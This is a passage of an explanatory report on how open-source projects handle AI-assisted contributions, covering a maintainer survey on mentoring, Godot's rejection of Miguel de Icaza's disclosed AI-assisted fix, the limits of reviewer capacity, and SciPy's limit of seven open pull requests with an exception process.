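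In the survey, 71 per cent of maintainers said that AI makes it easier to start contributing. But 46 per cent thought it increased newcomers' need for mentoring, while 32 per cent thought it reduced that need, as @IT reports. A project that turns newcomers away avoids the work of mentoring them now, but may later have fewer people who know the code well enough to review it.

Users lose fixes when a project refuses work because of how its author made it. De Icaza offered a small, tested fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI. The project rejected it under its rules. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements in its private copy, and he says AI has made such copies easy to maintain, so the team has little reason to submit them. De Icaza also argues a ban punishes honest authors and encourages others to keep quiet about their tools.

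Godot Engine (2026) explains that the project is cautious because it has few qualified reviewers and more contributions than they can handle, especially from newcomers. If reviewing de Icaza's fix had delayed a more important one, refusing his might have served users better. Nobody has measured this trade-off. Hora and Robbes call for research on how such restrictions affect legitimate contributors.

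The SciPy project, which develops a scientific software library, tried to reduce this burden when it set its own limit. It chose seven open pull requests, more than twice DataFusion's three, because some regular contributors lacked write access and often had several open at once. According to *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, a discussion Evgeni started, anyone who reaches the limit can ask for an exception in a short note, publicly or by email, without giving a reason.
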